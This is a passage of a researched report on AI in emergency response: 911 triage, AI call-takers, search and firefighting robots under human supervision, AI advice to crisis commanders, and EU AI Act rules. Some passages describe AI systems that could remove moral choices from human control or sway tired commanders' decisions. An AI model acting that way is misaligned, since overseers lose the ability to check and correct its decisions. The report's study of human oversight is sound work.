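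At a council hearing in September 2026, Fire Chief Harold Scoggins confirmed that dispatchers have the final say but acknowledged a gap in oversight, according to KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026). Councilmember Rob Saka insisted that people stay in the loop "end to end in the journey". People were already in the loop when a call was transferred, but the weakness came afterwards, because a dispatcher who never learns what happened to a transferred caller can't find out which prompts to distrust. City officials are now considering whether to track the waits, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026).

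The risk of a wrong prompt may also be higher for some callers. In a 2019 memo, a city technology officer warned the fire department about bias and recommended ways to reduce it, including a plan to tell the public. Little apparently came of the recommendations, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that the memo named accents, disabilities and race, and that experts want the city to suspend the system until it has completed a public evaluation. Research on other systems supports the concern about speech. In a study by Costa and colleagues, included in Lee's review, the best of three speech recognition programs made about 42 errors for every 100 words of emergency calls. No published figures show how Corti's system performs for different groups of callers in Seattle.

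### AI that answers the phone

In Copenhagen, Seattle and Sweden, a person talks to every caller. A growing number of American call centres now use AI to talk to callers, mostly on non-emergency lines. Staff shortages are the main reason, according to NPR's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026).

Three US counties have adopted or planned AI agents for non-emergency calls, leaving 911 calls to people. Government Technology reports that a voice agent now answers and routes non-emergency calls to the San Diego County Sheriff's Office, which gets up to 400,000 of them a year. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call-taker handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Salt Lake County planned to start using an AI agent on 4 December 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to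 Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

An AI system that handles only non-emergency calls will still encounter emergencies, because people in trouble sometimes call the wrong number. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* describes a storm during which the county's system flagged 149 calls to the non-emergency line as possible emergencies and transferred them to dispatchers, as its operators intended. One came from a woman whose husband, who had a health condition, was stuck in a chair lift between floors. The report doesn't include the number of emergencies the system failed to flag, which is the most important figure for safety.

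Vendors' figures don't supply this evidence either. Motorola Solutions, which makes San Diego's agent, advertises a "71% deflection rate", presumably the share of calls that no longer reach the main call centre. The rate measures how much work the staff were spared, and a caller who hung up in frustration could raise it as much as one who got the right answer.

New Orleans goes further and uses AI to answer some 911 calls. Its call centre receives more than a thousand emergency calls a day, according to *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), and a single crash can prompt dozens of them. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), a later, corrected account, reports that an AI agent asks these callers whether they are phoning about the known incident. Those who say yes get information, and the system transfers everyone else to a person. TechSpot's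 *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) adds that the city uses the agent only for some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes, when no call-taker is free.

When a caller says yes, no human handles the call. The case for this arrangement is that the caller would otherwise be waiting in a queue. In Kerr County, two dispatchers faced hundreds of calls on the morning of the flood. If most such calls repeat what the dispatchers already know, screening them gives the other callers a better chance of an answer. Waymo cut its backlog in a similar way, by having its cars send fewer queries.

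The danger is that a caller truthfully says yes but also knows something new, for example that a second car has gone into the canal. A follow-up question about injuries or any changes would catch some of these cases. April Heinze of NENA, an association for 911 professionals, told the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* that people who report an emergency should still hear a human voice. She also described operators answering hundreds of identical calls when they need to be sending help, which is the problem that makes centres try AI.

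None of these centres has published a comparison of callers who reached the AI with similar callers who reached a person or waited in the queue. A centre could arrange one without much difficulty by routing a random share of non-emergency calls to staff and having reviewers check a sample of the calls that the AI handled alone for missed emergencies. Until a centre does this, the safest rule is for the AI to transfer every doubtful call to a person, and for the centre to keep enough staff on duty to answer those calls.

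## Search, rescue and firefighting robots

A search robot works inside a collapsed building or over a burning hillside, often out of its operator's sight and sometimes out of radio contact. A rescue service can choose separately whether a human or the robot decides how the robot moves, where it looks, whether a shape on its camera is a person, and whom rescuers should reach first. Researchers have field-tested robots that make the first two decisions, but there is little beyond designs and simulations for the last.

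### Who decides what in a search

| Task | What a machine can do | What people usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Flying or driving | Steer, keep its balance, avoid obstacles | Taking over when the robot is stuck |
| Covering an area | Divide the area among robots and choose routes | Marking places to search first |
| Spotting a person | Flag shapes or heat that may be a person | Confirming or rejecting each sighting |
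| Choosing whom to reach first | Rank people by location or danger | The decision itself, or the priorities behind it |

In practice these tasks overlap. In *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026) describe an operator driving a ground robot towards a survivor when debris blocks the way. The operator decides not to call a drone for help because that would take time, picks another route, puts stability ahead of speed and steers round the debris. They sort such decisions into six levels, from the meaning of the mission down to braking. Their simulator records who makes each decision, but they have not yet used it to test which decisions a machine should make.

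One operation can also combine different levels of control. *Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming* (Al-Husseini, Wray and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a simulation of the first response to a wildfire. Drones chose their own flight paths to track the fire, while a helicopter crew received suggestions for where to drop water and flew there using its usual procedures. The method did up to 242% better than standard tactics and a simpler planner on moderate fires, and up to 60% better on fast ones. No real pilots took part, so the simulation doesn't show how often a crew would reject a suggestion or whether it would be right to do so.

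Fire services in the field keep much more control. Rotterdam's fire department uses robots to explore and put out fires in buildings too dangerous for people, but firefighters mostly drive such machines by remote control (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024, *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*). In 2019, Paris firefighters also used remote control to drive a robot called Colossus into Notre-Dame and spray water under the burning roof.

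A practical reason for people to keep checking what the cameras detect is that the software can make mistakes in a real search that tests did not reveal. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Manzini and Murphy, who ran detection software on drone pictures from a real search for a missing hiker in Japan. The software matched the best results on a standard set of test images, but on the real pictures it mistook branches and rocks for people and failed to identify victims. Image recognition has improved since then, but a good score on test images is still weak evidence that an emergency service can stop checking.

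### Missions with and without a human steering

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022), an Australian study, is the most direct test of how much human steering a robot search needs. It used a robot team that had tied for the top score in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The robots explore an unknown course and look for objects such as ropes, drills, and mannequins representing survivors. An object counts if the team reports the right type and locates it to within five metres.

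The study covers 16 missions. For four of them, the researchers reanalysed earlier hour-long runs in natural caves. The other 12 were half-hour runs at a test site in Brisbane, with 16 objects hidden each time. Two expert operators took turns supervising three or four robots, some on tracks and some on four legs. In half the runs, the operator could redirect or drive the robots. In the other half, the operator had to leave them alone, even when one was obviously stuck, though safety staff could stop a robot that was about to cause damage.

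The table pairs each steered run with the unsteered run that the same operator did next on the same course.

| Pair | Course | Objects found with steering | Objects found without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | A | 16 | 13 |
| 3 | B | 14 | 7 |
| 4 | B | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | C | 15 | 14 |
| 6 | C | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which matches their mission lists only if it includes two objects that the operator confirmed after time ran out. By either count, most of the gap comes from the third pair. A new obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the robots explored the area beyond it only when the operator steered them through. Yet in the fourth pair the robots found 14 objects on the same course without steering. If we leave out the third pair, the score is 76 to 72 out of 80, which is too close to show that steering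 helps on a routine search. It may still be worth having an operator available for the occasional run that goes badly wrong.

The runs without steering were also less autonomous than the study's title suggests, because the detection software raised so many false alarms that the operator had to check every sighting in both conditions. The experiment therefore tested whether people should steer, and we can't learn from it what would happen if nobody checked the pictures.

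When operators could steer the robots, they mostly gave instructions, such as to explore one region first, and left the robots to work out how to follow them. The robots spent 70% of the time following such instructions, and operators drove a robot directly for only about two minutes per mission. Steered teams covered about 11% more ground than unsteered teams and found their first object after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds.

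But steering distracted the operators from the pictures. They took an average of roughly three and a half minutes to report a detection with steering, compared with under two minutes without it. In the first steered run, a robot detected the mannequin survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't report it until 13 minutes 50 seconds. In the matching run without steering, the robots took more than four minutes to detect the mannequin, but the operator reported it at 7 minutes 44 seconds. The researchers note that the operators weren't trying to report as fast as possible. A rescue service would be, and it might do better to have one person steer and another check the pictures.

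Watching the robots work alone made the operators more willing to let them. One concluded it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason". The same operator recalled an earlier cave run in which people who distrusted the software took control and rolled the robots over. Another admitted to stepping in more often on a day when he was in a bad mood.

The study is of limited use to rescue services for two reasons. The steered run always came first, so each operator already knew where the objects were when checking pictures in the second run. Searching the test site was also much easier than a real underground search. In the natural caves, the team found only 16 of 44 objects, and the operator picked out two of those 16 from the map.

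### Who should step in

Robinson's two operators had each worked on about 100 missions, far more than most fire services could expect of their staff. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested people with less experience. Their study qualifies Robinson's result but isn't an independent check on it, because the two studies share an author and much of the robot software.

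Twenty-seven people watched the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each could intervene once per tunnel by setting a point for the robot to drive to, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered. Eleven participants were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced.

The novices stepped in earliest, often as soon as the robot paused or came close to a wall. Intermediate and expert operators gave it more time to recover by itself. The robot covered more ground after their interventions than it did alone, but novices' interventions made no significant difference. The novices were nevertheless as confident as the experts, with average self-ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, although only 19 of the 27 participants gave a rating. These findings are preliminary because the study had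 only five experts and one intervention per tunnel. The analysis also appears to treat each person's four attempts as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

In one of the four tunnels, the robot did best without help. Late in the mission, though not stuck, it chose to go back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Few participants noticed, and most had already used their single intervention on something else or placed it badly. Jiang and colleagues also found that most participants would rather the robot asked for help than have to judge when to step in. This would work for a robot that can detect that it has stopped moving, but it would not have worked in that tunnel because the software did not register a problem.

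Novices can still be useful if they have the right job. In *I call shotgun!*, an older study of more than 100 novices using a search robot, people did best when the robot drove and they focused on searching, giving the robot only occasional directions. Robinson's experts chose to work in a similar way. A service with few trained operators could therefore let volunteers check pictures and suggest places to look, and have only experienced staff take over the driving from the robot.

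### How many drones one person can supervise

How many drones or robots one person can control depends on how much the person has to do for each one. Barr and colleagues cite research in which operators with demanding control tasks worked well with two drones, but even experienced operators had trouble with three. Robinson and colleagues cite a range of four to eight robots per operator when the robots do most of the work themselves.

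Barr's own experiment used six simulated drones to search a town for missing people. When the software detected someone with fairly high confidence, the drone stopped and waited for the operator to look. When confidence was lower, the drone searched around the spot, and the operator could look if there was time. If confidence did not rise, the software dismissed the sighting, even if nobody had looked at it. A person had to approve every reported find.

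The researchers then added an "advising agent", a program that suggested what the operator should do next, such as dealing with a stuck drone or changing the confidence level at which the software raises an alert. Operators could ignore its suggestions. Participants, mostly technology workers and computer science students, ran two searches with the advice and two without. With the advice, they found 20% more targets and scanned 26.2% more of the area, and they rated their workload about the same.

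The improvement in targets found is less certain than its p-value of 0.04 suggests, because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which also checks whether the advice does harm, would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for the area scanned is much stronger (p = 0.002).

Afterwards, participants said they could manage 7.54 drones on average with the advice and 6.83 without it. Every search used six drones, so the study did not test these estimates. Jiang's confident novices show that people's sense of their own ability can be a poor guide. To find the real limit, researchers would have to vary the number of drones and record when operators start to miss people.

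The limit also depends on the terrain, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each drone raises an alert every two minutes and the operator needs 15 seconds to judge it. Six drones then take up 45 seconds of every minute, and eight take up all of it. If the drones move on to woodland and false alarms double the number of alerts, four drones take up all of the operator's time. Remote staff who supervise driverless cars face the same problem when many cars need help at once.

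Raising the threshold for an alert is one way to reduce the number of alerts. Barr and colleagues simulated this using records of eight earlier operators. A higher threshold led to the most finds for five of them, and a lower one did so for none. Fewer alerts gave the simulated operators more time for the strong ones. However, a higher threshold also means that the software dismisses more faint sightings without a human check, and some of those may be people. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore making a decision about rescue, even if it appears on the screen as a technical setting.

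### Decisions about who is saved

Some decisions in a fire are plainly moral, such as whether to keep firefighters out of an unsafe building when people are trapped inside. Verhagen and colleagues describe a robot that would explain the circumstances in morally sensitive situations and leave the decision to its human operator. It would make routine decisions itself, though the operator could take back any of them. The robot would learn from people's answers to questionnaires which situations are morally sensitive, using signs such as the number of victims, how long the fire has burned and the risk of collapse.

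Nobody has yet shown that this design works. In the study, five academic experts on meaningful human control discussed six deliberately provocative statements online for about an hour and a half. Although the title mentions human-robot teams for firefighting, no robot or firefighter took part. The researchers did not measure effects on control, workload or trust, so the lighter workload they list among the design's advantages is only what they expect.

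The discussion is still useful for planning a real test. The design's weak point is that the robot decides which decisions reach the operator, so its mistakes can remove a moral choice from human control without anyone noticing. Verhagen and colleagues propose measuring how often the operator catches these mistakes. If the robot wrongly kept 20 sensitive decisions for itself and the operator took back 14, the hit rate would be 70%. Two of the experts thought this rate mattered much more than the number of times an operator stepped in needlessly. That makes sense if the aim is to keep someone responsible. In a fire, however, another decision may go unchecked while the operator is intervening needlessly, so a trial should count both.

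All five experts agreed that a robot is not under meaningful human control if its operators miss a decision because they are overloaded. They also warned against judging control by a single outcome, because a person in full control can make a bad choice and a poorly supervised robot can succeed by chance.

In *FireGround*, a newer benchmark by Zu, Lu and colleagues (2026), AI models make these choices alone as they direct firefighting and rescue robots in simulated burning houses. A robot that finds someone near a fire can lead the person out at once or put the fire out first, which may reduce the person's exposure but delays the escape. The fire keeps spreading while the model computes its answer. People had already settled the main moral question by ranking civilians' safety above property.

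In several settings, the models did worse with camera images than with an exact list of what was burning and where. Exploring more of the house did not consistently improve the results either. Zu and colleagues conclude that the models had difficulty balancing the search for information against the need to act. This is a reason for caution about giving such models control at a real fire, where smoke obscures the cameras and there is no exact list of what is burning. But no human operators attempted the same fires, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a person would have chosen better.

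### Swarms and the nearest operator

In a drone swarm, each aircraft follows fairly simple rules and coordinates with the others, without a central controller directing every move. An operator who tried to steer 50 of them one by one would lose the benefit of the swarm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) examines what human control could mean for such a swarm. The report comes from STEADFAST, a Dutch project developing swarms for armed forces and emergency services.

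Longo argues that operators can be responsible without overseeing everything, as long as they can understand what the system is doing, challenge it and respond to what they learn. The swarm also has to follow the "values, purposes, and changing instructions" of the people responsible for it. On this view, people could set the priorities and the acceptable risks while the drones fly themselves. For example, a fire commander might order a swarm to search a school before a car park and accept the loss of two drones in the search.

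Such instructions need care, because a swarm can only act on what its sensors detect. Longo warns that rescuers may end up helping only the people the system can detect, and overlook needs that are hard to measure. A swarm that ranked people by their heat signatures might put someone buried under thick rubble last. The commander would have to know this when setting priorities, and keep some drones or people for places where the sensors work poorly.

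STEADFAST is also exploring systems that shift tasks from the operator to the swarm when signals such as brain activity suggest overload. This could prevent the kind of missed decision that worried Verhagen's experts. But the operator might not know why control had shifted, and would get less practice at difficult judgements while still being accountable for them.

Longo's main warning is that after an accident, designers, managers and trainers can each point to someone else, and the blame tends to fall on the operator closest to the machine. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Longo recommends assigning responsibilities explicitly and recording the operator's reasons at the time as well as the outcome.

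Longo offers no new data to test this argument and acknowledges reviewing the literature selectively. The crash in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the backup driver but not Uber, fits the warning, but one case can't show how often this happens. An emergency service can still act on the warning with little effort by writing down, before it buys a swarm, who is responsible for the detection threshold, the search priorities and the number of drones per operator.

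### Following a robot out of a fire

People caught in an emergency may have to decide, without any training, whether to trust a robot. Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested this at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A robot labelled as an emergency guide led volunteers one at a time to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. An alarm then sounded, and when the volunteers opened the door they saw artificial smoke and the robot, which was pointing towards an exit they had not used before. They could also have left the way they had come in, past a lit exit sign. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier.

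The researchers then tested worse robot failures with smaller groups. In one test, the robot directed six people towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Two followed its directions, two stayed beside it until a researcher fetched them, and two left by the exit they knew.

Volunteers in a university building may have been more willing to follow the robot because they assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. The experiment also did not compare the robot with a human guide who had made the same mistake. People might follow anyone or anything that looked official in a smoky corridor.

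Other experiments by members of the same group found the opposite. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people to find their way out of a virtual maze with or without a robot guide. After the robot had performed poorly, participants' reported trust in it fell by 53%, and those who distrusted it usually chose to go on without it. Unlike in the original experiment, participants sat at a computer and faced no smoke or alarm. The different results could be due to the urgency, the robot's physical presence or the kind of mistake it made. An independent team would need to run the original experiment in another building, with a human guide for comparison, to separate these explanations.

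Until then, a fire service should not count on evacuees to notice that a robot is leading them the wrong way. Someone outside the building has to be able to stop the robot or correct its directions. If the robot loses contact or can't determine its location, it should switch off its guide signals so that people look for the exit signs.

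## AI advice to crisis commanders

A dispatcher choosing between two patients is trying to judge which is sicker, but crisis commanders often face choices with no comparable agreed measure. In a flood, evacuating one district first leaves another in danger for longer. Giving every household the same amount of drinking water leaves large families with less per person. Closing schools in an epidemic can protect grandparents but disrupt children's education and reduce parents' wages. Better forecasts help with all these decisions, but they don't determine how much one group should lose for another's benefit.

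### Language models in operations centres

In an emergency operations centre, staff from several agencies coordinate the response to a disaster. A language model can condense their incoming messages into a summary, compare it with the emergency plan and suggest options. An AI agent, which carries out a series of steps using other software, could also check road closures, simulate an evacuation and draft the evacuation order. Each step depends on the one before, so if the summary leaves out the only report of a closed bridge, every option may send people across it, and the commander who picks one has no reason to suspect a problem.

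According to SAPEA, people increasingly use language models for rapid feedback or as a "co-pilot" on crisis decisions, but research on this is sparse. Public descriptions mostly cover prototypes and plans. Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) presents a research tool that sorts disaster, weather and humanitarian reports to help emergency staff quickly find the relevant ones. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency ITU, lists a decision-support tool called "AI Digital Assistant ECHO" among uses that an international initiative is considering. The European Commission (2025) includes evacuation planning among AI's capabilities and cites its satellite mapping service as an example of AI supporting decisions. None of these accounts describes a commander using a language model's plan in a real disaster, or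 what happened when its advice was wrong.

Adoption figures from call centres don't fill this gap. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded wanted it to start with routine tasks such as transcription and translation, which are very different from deciding whom to evacuate.

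### An experiment with scored decisions

*Structured AI decision-making in disaster management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system with people who had experienced disasters. It divided each scenario into five "levels", meaning stages of a task rather than levels of human control.

| Level | Material | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tweet with a picture | Informative; not informative |
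| 2 | Tweet with a picture | Affected people; damaged infrastructure; rescue, volunteering or donations; other relevant information |
| 3 | Tweet with a picture | Little or no damage; severe damage |
| 4 | Satellite image | No damage; major damage |
| 5 | Drone image | Building not damaged; building destroyed |

At each level, one model gave every possible answer a confidence score. A second program, trained by trial and error, used those scores to either choose an answer or request another item of data. A correct answer added one point, a wrong answer subtracted five, and each request subtracted one, so the maximum for a scenario was five points.

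The researchers recruited 61 people through social media and personal contacts. Twelve were "stakeholders" in rescue or relief work, 19 were disaster victims and 30 were volunteers. They judged the same kinds of material in a web application, without the confidence scores. Together they answered 63.3% correctly, compared with 88% for the program. Dcruz and colleagues describe this as 38.93% higher accuracy, a relative figure that corresponds to a difference of about 25 percentage points.

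The paper also reports that the program was 60.94% more stable than a simpler one that always chose the answer with the highest confidence score. This comparison didn't include the human participants. The simpler program was right 82% of the time, and its accuracy varied more between scenarios (a standard deviation of 0.38, compared with 0.15).

Some of the paper's results are inconsistent. It reports that 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios got the perfect score of five, but also that the average score was 1.4. Even if all the other scenarios had got the lowest possible score, minus five, the average would be about 4.6. The 88% figure therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

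The comparison may also have been unfair to people. When the researchers simplified the damage categories, they counted minor damage as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images. The program could learn this difference from tens of thousands of examples, while the participants had only a short training section. Stakeholders scored 65.2% and victims 65.8%, which suggests that professional experience did not help much on the test.

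A scored scenario can measure how well a person or program sorts information when the right answer is already known, and commanders need that sorting done well. But the tweets in this experiment came from disasters in 2017 and the drone images from the aftermath of Hurricane Michael in 2018, so no scenario followed a single disaster. Nobody had to revise an earlier judgement as the situation changed, or decide which of two damaged streets should get the only crane.

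A more realistic exercise could include such choices, but its designers would have to decide how much each outcome counts. Even this simple scoring system contains a value judgement, because it deducts five points both for overlooking a destroyed building and for reporting an intact one as destroyed, although the first mistake could leave someone under the rubble. The experiment also never showed people the AI's advice, so it can't indicate how much control a commander should keep.

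### Four kinds of decision to keep from AI

SAPEA names four areas where it considers AI inadequate. The first is moral trade-offs. SAPEA argues that many of the values involved are too abstract to formalise, that AI can't take part in democratic deliberation, and that it is questionable whether AI has a mandate to make or even support such decisions. The second is decisions that depend on local context, because a system trained elsewhere may recommend something unsuitable. The third is unprecedented crises, for which there are no suitable training data and in which people may have to rethink what the problem is. The fourth is trust and relationships, which SAPEA would leave to people, for instance when European governments with competing interests have to keep cooperating.

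Some of these arguments, including the one about local context, concern ability, so they might not hold for better models. An image classifier trained on one region can't read a note about another, but a current language model can read a town's emergency plan, the report on its last flood and that morning's messages. It still lacks information that nobody has written down, such as which neighbourhood distrusts the police. An official sent from the capital may not know that either, but can ask residents who do.

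SAPEA's claim that reframing a new problem "remains beyond AI's capabilities" is harder to defend in late 2026, when the best models can handle many unfamiliar problems. But solving a problem with a checkable answer doesn't show that a model would notice, in the first week of a pandemic, that officials were working on the wrong problem. Exercises with invented hazards could test this. Human teams should do the same exercises, since they also have no past cases to learn from in a new crisis.

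The argument about relationships concerns both ability and authority. A model may well write a more tactful request to a neighbouring government than an exhausted official would. But a minister's promise to send rescue teams is credible because the minister can order them to go and will have to deal with that government again. Kates and Martuscello, in *Keeping humans in the loop*, expect emergency managers to work with AI agents and focus more on responsibilities that need a trusted human presence.

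Whether software has a mandate to make these decisions is a question of authority, so better models can't settle it. Even if a model reasoned about ethics better than any mayor, people whose district had to wait for the buses couldn't question it at a public meeting or vote it out of office. Most fire chiefs are unelected too, and hospitals ration care by rules nobody voted on, but fire chiefs answer to an elected government, and doctors answer to courts and professional bodies. The mandate argument therefore allows a council to adopt a rule and let software apply it, as long as the council answers for the result, but it doesn't allow the software to choose the rule. This limit is narrower than SAPEA's and easier to defend, because a commander's decision doesn't become more democratic if the commander refuses even to see a calculation of who would be left behind.

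### An evacuation inside a moral operational design domain

*Meaningful human control*, by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, provides a way to write such limits down. Its "moral operational design domain" covers both where a system can work and where it ought to, given the values of the people it affects. The paper illustrates the difference with a hammer, which can injure someone but ought only to drive nails. Its longer examples are automated cars and hiring, but the idea also applies to an evacuation.

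Suppose a flood will reach two districts in three hours, and the available buses have 1,000 places. The north has 2,000 residents, each with a 1% chance of dying if they stay. The south has 500 care-home residents, each with a 3% chance, but each needs four places for wheelchairs and equipment. Sending every bus north would move 1,000 people and prevent ten deaths on average. Sending them all south would move 250 people and prevent 7.5. The buses would go north if the aim were to save the most lives, but south if it were to help those in most danger first. The table shows how a council might set the limits for its planning software.

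| Task | Can the software do it? | Ought it to? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast when the water will arrive | Yes, if tests on this river support it | Yes |
| Calculate how many people each plan would move | Yes, with current data on roads and buses | Yes |
| Show who would be left behind | Yes | Yes |
| Choose between north and south | Yes, once it has a rule | Only by a rule the council has adopted |
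| Depart from the rule | Possibly | No; a named official decides |

The council would have to agree on the rule before the flood, as aid agencies do with their triggers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest interviews and workshops to find out which moral reasons matter, so people from both districts should take part. The researchers accept that the boundaries will stay blurred, because people disagree about values and can't put numbers on all of them. So someone must be able to depart from the rule, for example if they learn that the care homes have a safe upper floor.

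That official also needs to be able to assess the plan before signing it. *Meaningful human control* adopts the principle that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A manager who signs off an AI's hiring recommendations without taking part in the assessment has authority without ability. So would an official who received the evacuation plan two minutes before the buses had to leave. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want records that link each outcome to the human decisions behind it, which here would include the council's vote. They developed these ideas in discussions among researchers from several fields, and did not test whether the ideas lead to better decisions.

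### Urgent decisions shared by many people

Tina Comes, who chaired SAPEA's working group, argued in 2024 that urban crises combine urgency with complexity. Officials usually take longer over decisions with far-reaching effects, and may spend years planning a new flood defence. In a crisis, they may have only days or hours to make equally far-reaching decisions, such as imposing lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also have to make many of these decisions at once.

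No one person makes all the decisions in a crisis. Police, hospitals, companies, volunteers and residents act at the same time, and their roles change as the crisis develops. Comes doubts that people under such pressure could control or override every AI system they deal with. Even if they could, the systems might conflict. Police software could send evacuees down a road that hospital software had reserved for ambulances, and an attentive supervisor at each system might see nothing wrong. An override button on each system would not prevent the resulting traffic jam unless someone could see both plans and had authority over both systems.

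Comes also points out that automation has supporters even in slower crises, such as food shortages, where they hope it will make decisions more transparent and less political. But automation gives more power to whoever chooses the data and the threshold for aid. Comes bases these arguments on earlier research into crisis decisions, not on trials of AI in command posts, and recommends simulation games to study how people and AI work together.

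### Tired officials and persuasive advice

The case for leaving these decisions to people has to consider how well people decide after 20 hours on duty. Comes notes that overloaded officials tend to focus on immediate, local problems, neglect long-term consequences, and often fail to correct early mistakes. In Kerr County, the officials who should have taken charge were away or asleep when the warning came. A fair comparison would judge AI against commanders working under these real conditions.

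Dcruz and colleagues offer weak evidence for their claim that they saw fatigue in their experiment. They point to the most active person in each group, such as a stakeholder who averaged 58.9% over 18 scenarios, but an average can't show whether that person got worse over time. Victims completed the most scenarios per person, yet their accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other two groups.

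Fatigue is a good reason to want AI advice. A model could remind a commander of a forgotten district or work out how a decision would affect the response next week. Fatigue is a weaker reason to give AI the authority to decide, because shifts, deputies and rules agreed in advance also help tired commanders. It also makes a commander's check on the AI's advice less reliable, since someone too tired to think of an alternative plan is probably too tired to find the flaw in the one proposed.

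Advice can also change a decision that a person formally makes. The Swedish dispatchers chose the patient the model ranked first much more often when they could see its score, and the patients' vital signs suggest that this probably helped. Commanders choosing between the north and the south have no such measure, so if a model moved them towards one district, nobody could tell from the results alone whether they were choosing better.

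SAPEA adds that training on human feedback can make a model's answers less varied, which is a problem when an unlikely scenario matters most. Models may also reinforce what a user already believes, and officials who routinely pass hard choices to them may lose practice in moral judgement. These concerns come mostly from general research, so how serious they are in a command post is unknown.

A commander could reduce the influence of AI advice by writing down priorities before opening the AI's plan, much as radiologists in the Swedish screening trial read each image before turning on the AI's marks. Staff could also ask for the best plan under each competing rule, so that a single recommended plan doesn't determine which rule they follow. Both steps take little time, and an exercise could test whether they change commanders' decisions.

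### What the Chief Scientific Advisors recommend

The European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors responded to SAPEA's review with a six-page statement, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025). According to UCP Knowledge Network's *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*, the statement stresses that AI tools must not replace inclusive decision-making, and sets conditions to meet before the EU uses them widely in crisis management.

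A summary published with SAPEA's review lists six recommendations. Two would address the shortage of public information: a formal assessment of the tools' risks, and an inventory of those that national agencies may already be using. The advisors also want people to remain at the centre of decisions, though the summary doesn't specify how much control they should have. For broader advice, the advisors refer to the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Strategic crisis management in the EU* (2022).

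Another recommendation is to consider what else the money and effort could achieve. According to SAPEA's account of the advice, the risk assessment should also compare AI with other options. For a county like Kerr, an obvious alternative to planning software would be paying a deputy to work overnight.

The last recommendation is to train staff to use both AI and non-AI tools. Comes told the UCP Knowledge Network that Europe often depends on technology developed elsewhere, which could suddenly become unavailable. A power or network failure could have the same effect during a disaster, so in some exercises staff should have to draw up the evacuation plan without the model.

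## What European and American law requires

The Chief Scientific Advisors can only recommend that people stay at the centre of crisis decisions. The EU's 2024 AI Act will require some human oversight, but its rules for high-risk AI don't apply until December 2027 and cover only some emergency uses. In the United States, federal rules apply to the government's own AI and don't bind local 911 centres.

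### Emergency uses on the high-risk list

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for uses that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses. Point 5(d) covers AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders or sets their priorities, or triages patients in emergency care. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) applies point 5(d) to examples.

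| What the AI does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker spot a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and triggers a dispatch or recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
| Interprets fire or flood risk so that commanders can place crews in advance | On the list, but exempt |
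| Shows a commander where casualties are, without ranking them | On the list, but exempt |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Not on the list |
| Forecasts floods or monitors seismic activity, with no link to dispatch | Not on the list |

The program in the Copenhagen trial would be high-risk even though dispatchers could ignore its alerts. According to the European Commission, systems are listed as high-risk because of their intended purpose, and human involvement doesn't exempt them.

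Human involvement can still help a system qualify for an exemption. The provider (the company or body that develops the system) may claim one if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. The draft exempts the tool for placing crews in advance because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm the result. Under the draft, though, adding a person isn't enough by itself to earn an exemption. A tired commander might also follow "preparatory intelligence" about where to put crews as readily as a firm recommendation, but only a tool that makes firm recommendations would come with a legal duty to make the commander's check effective.

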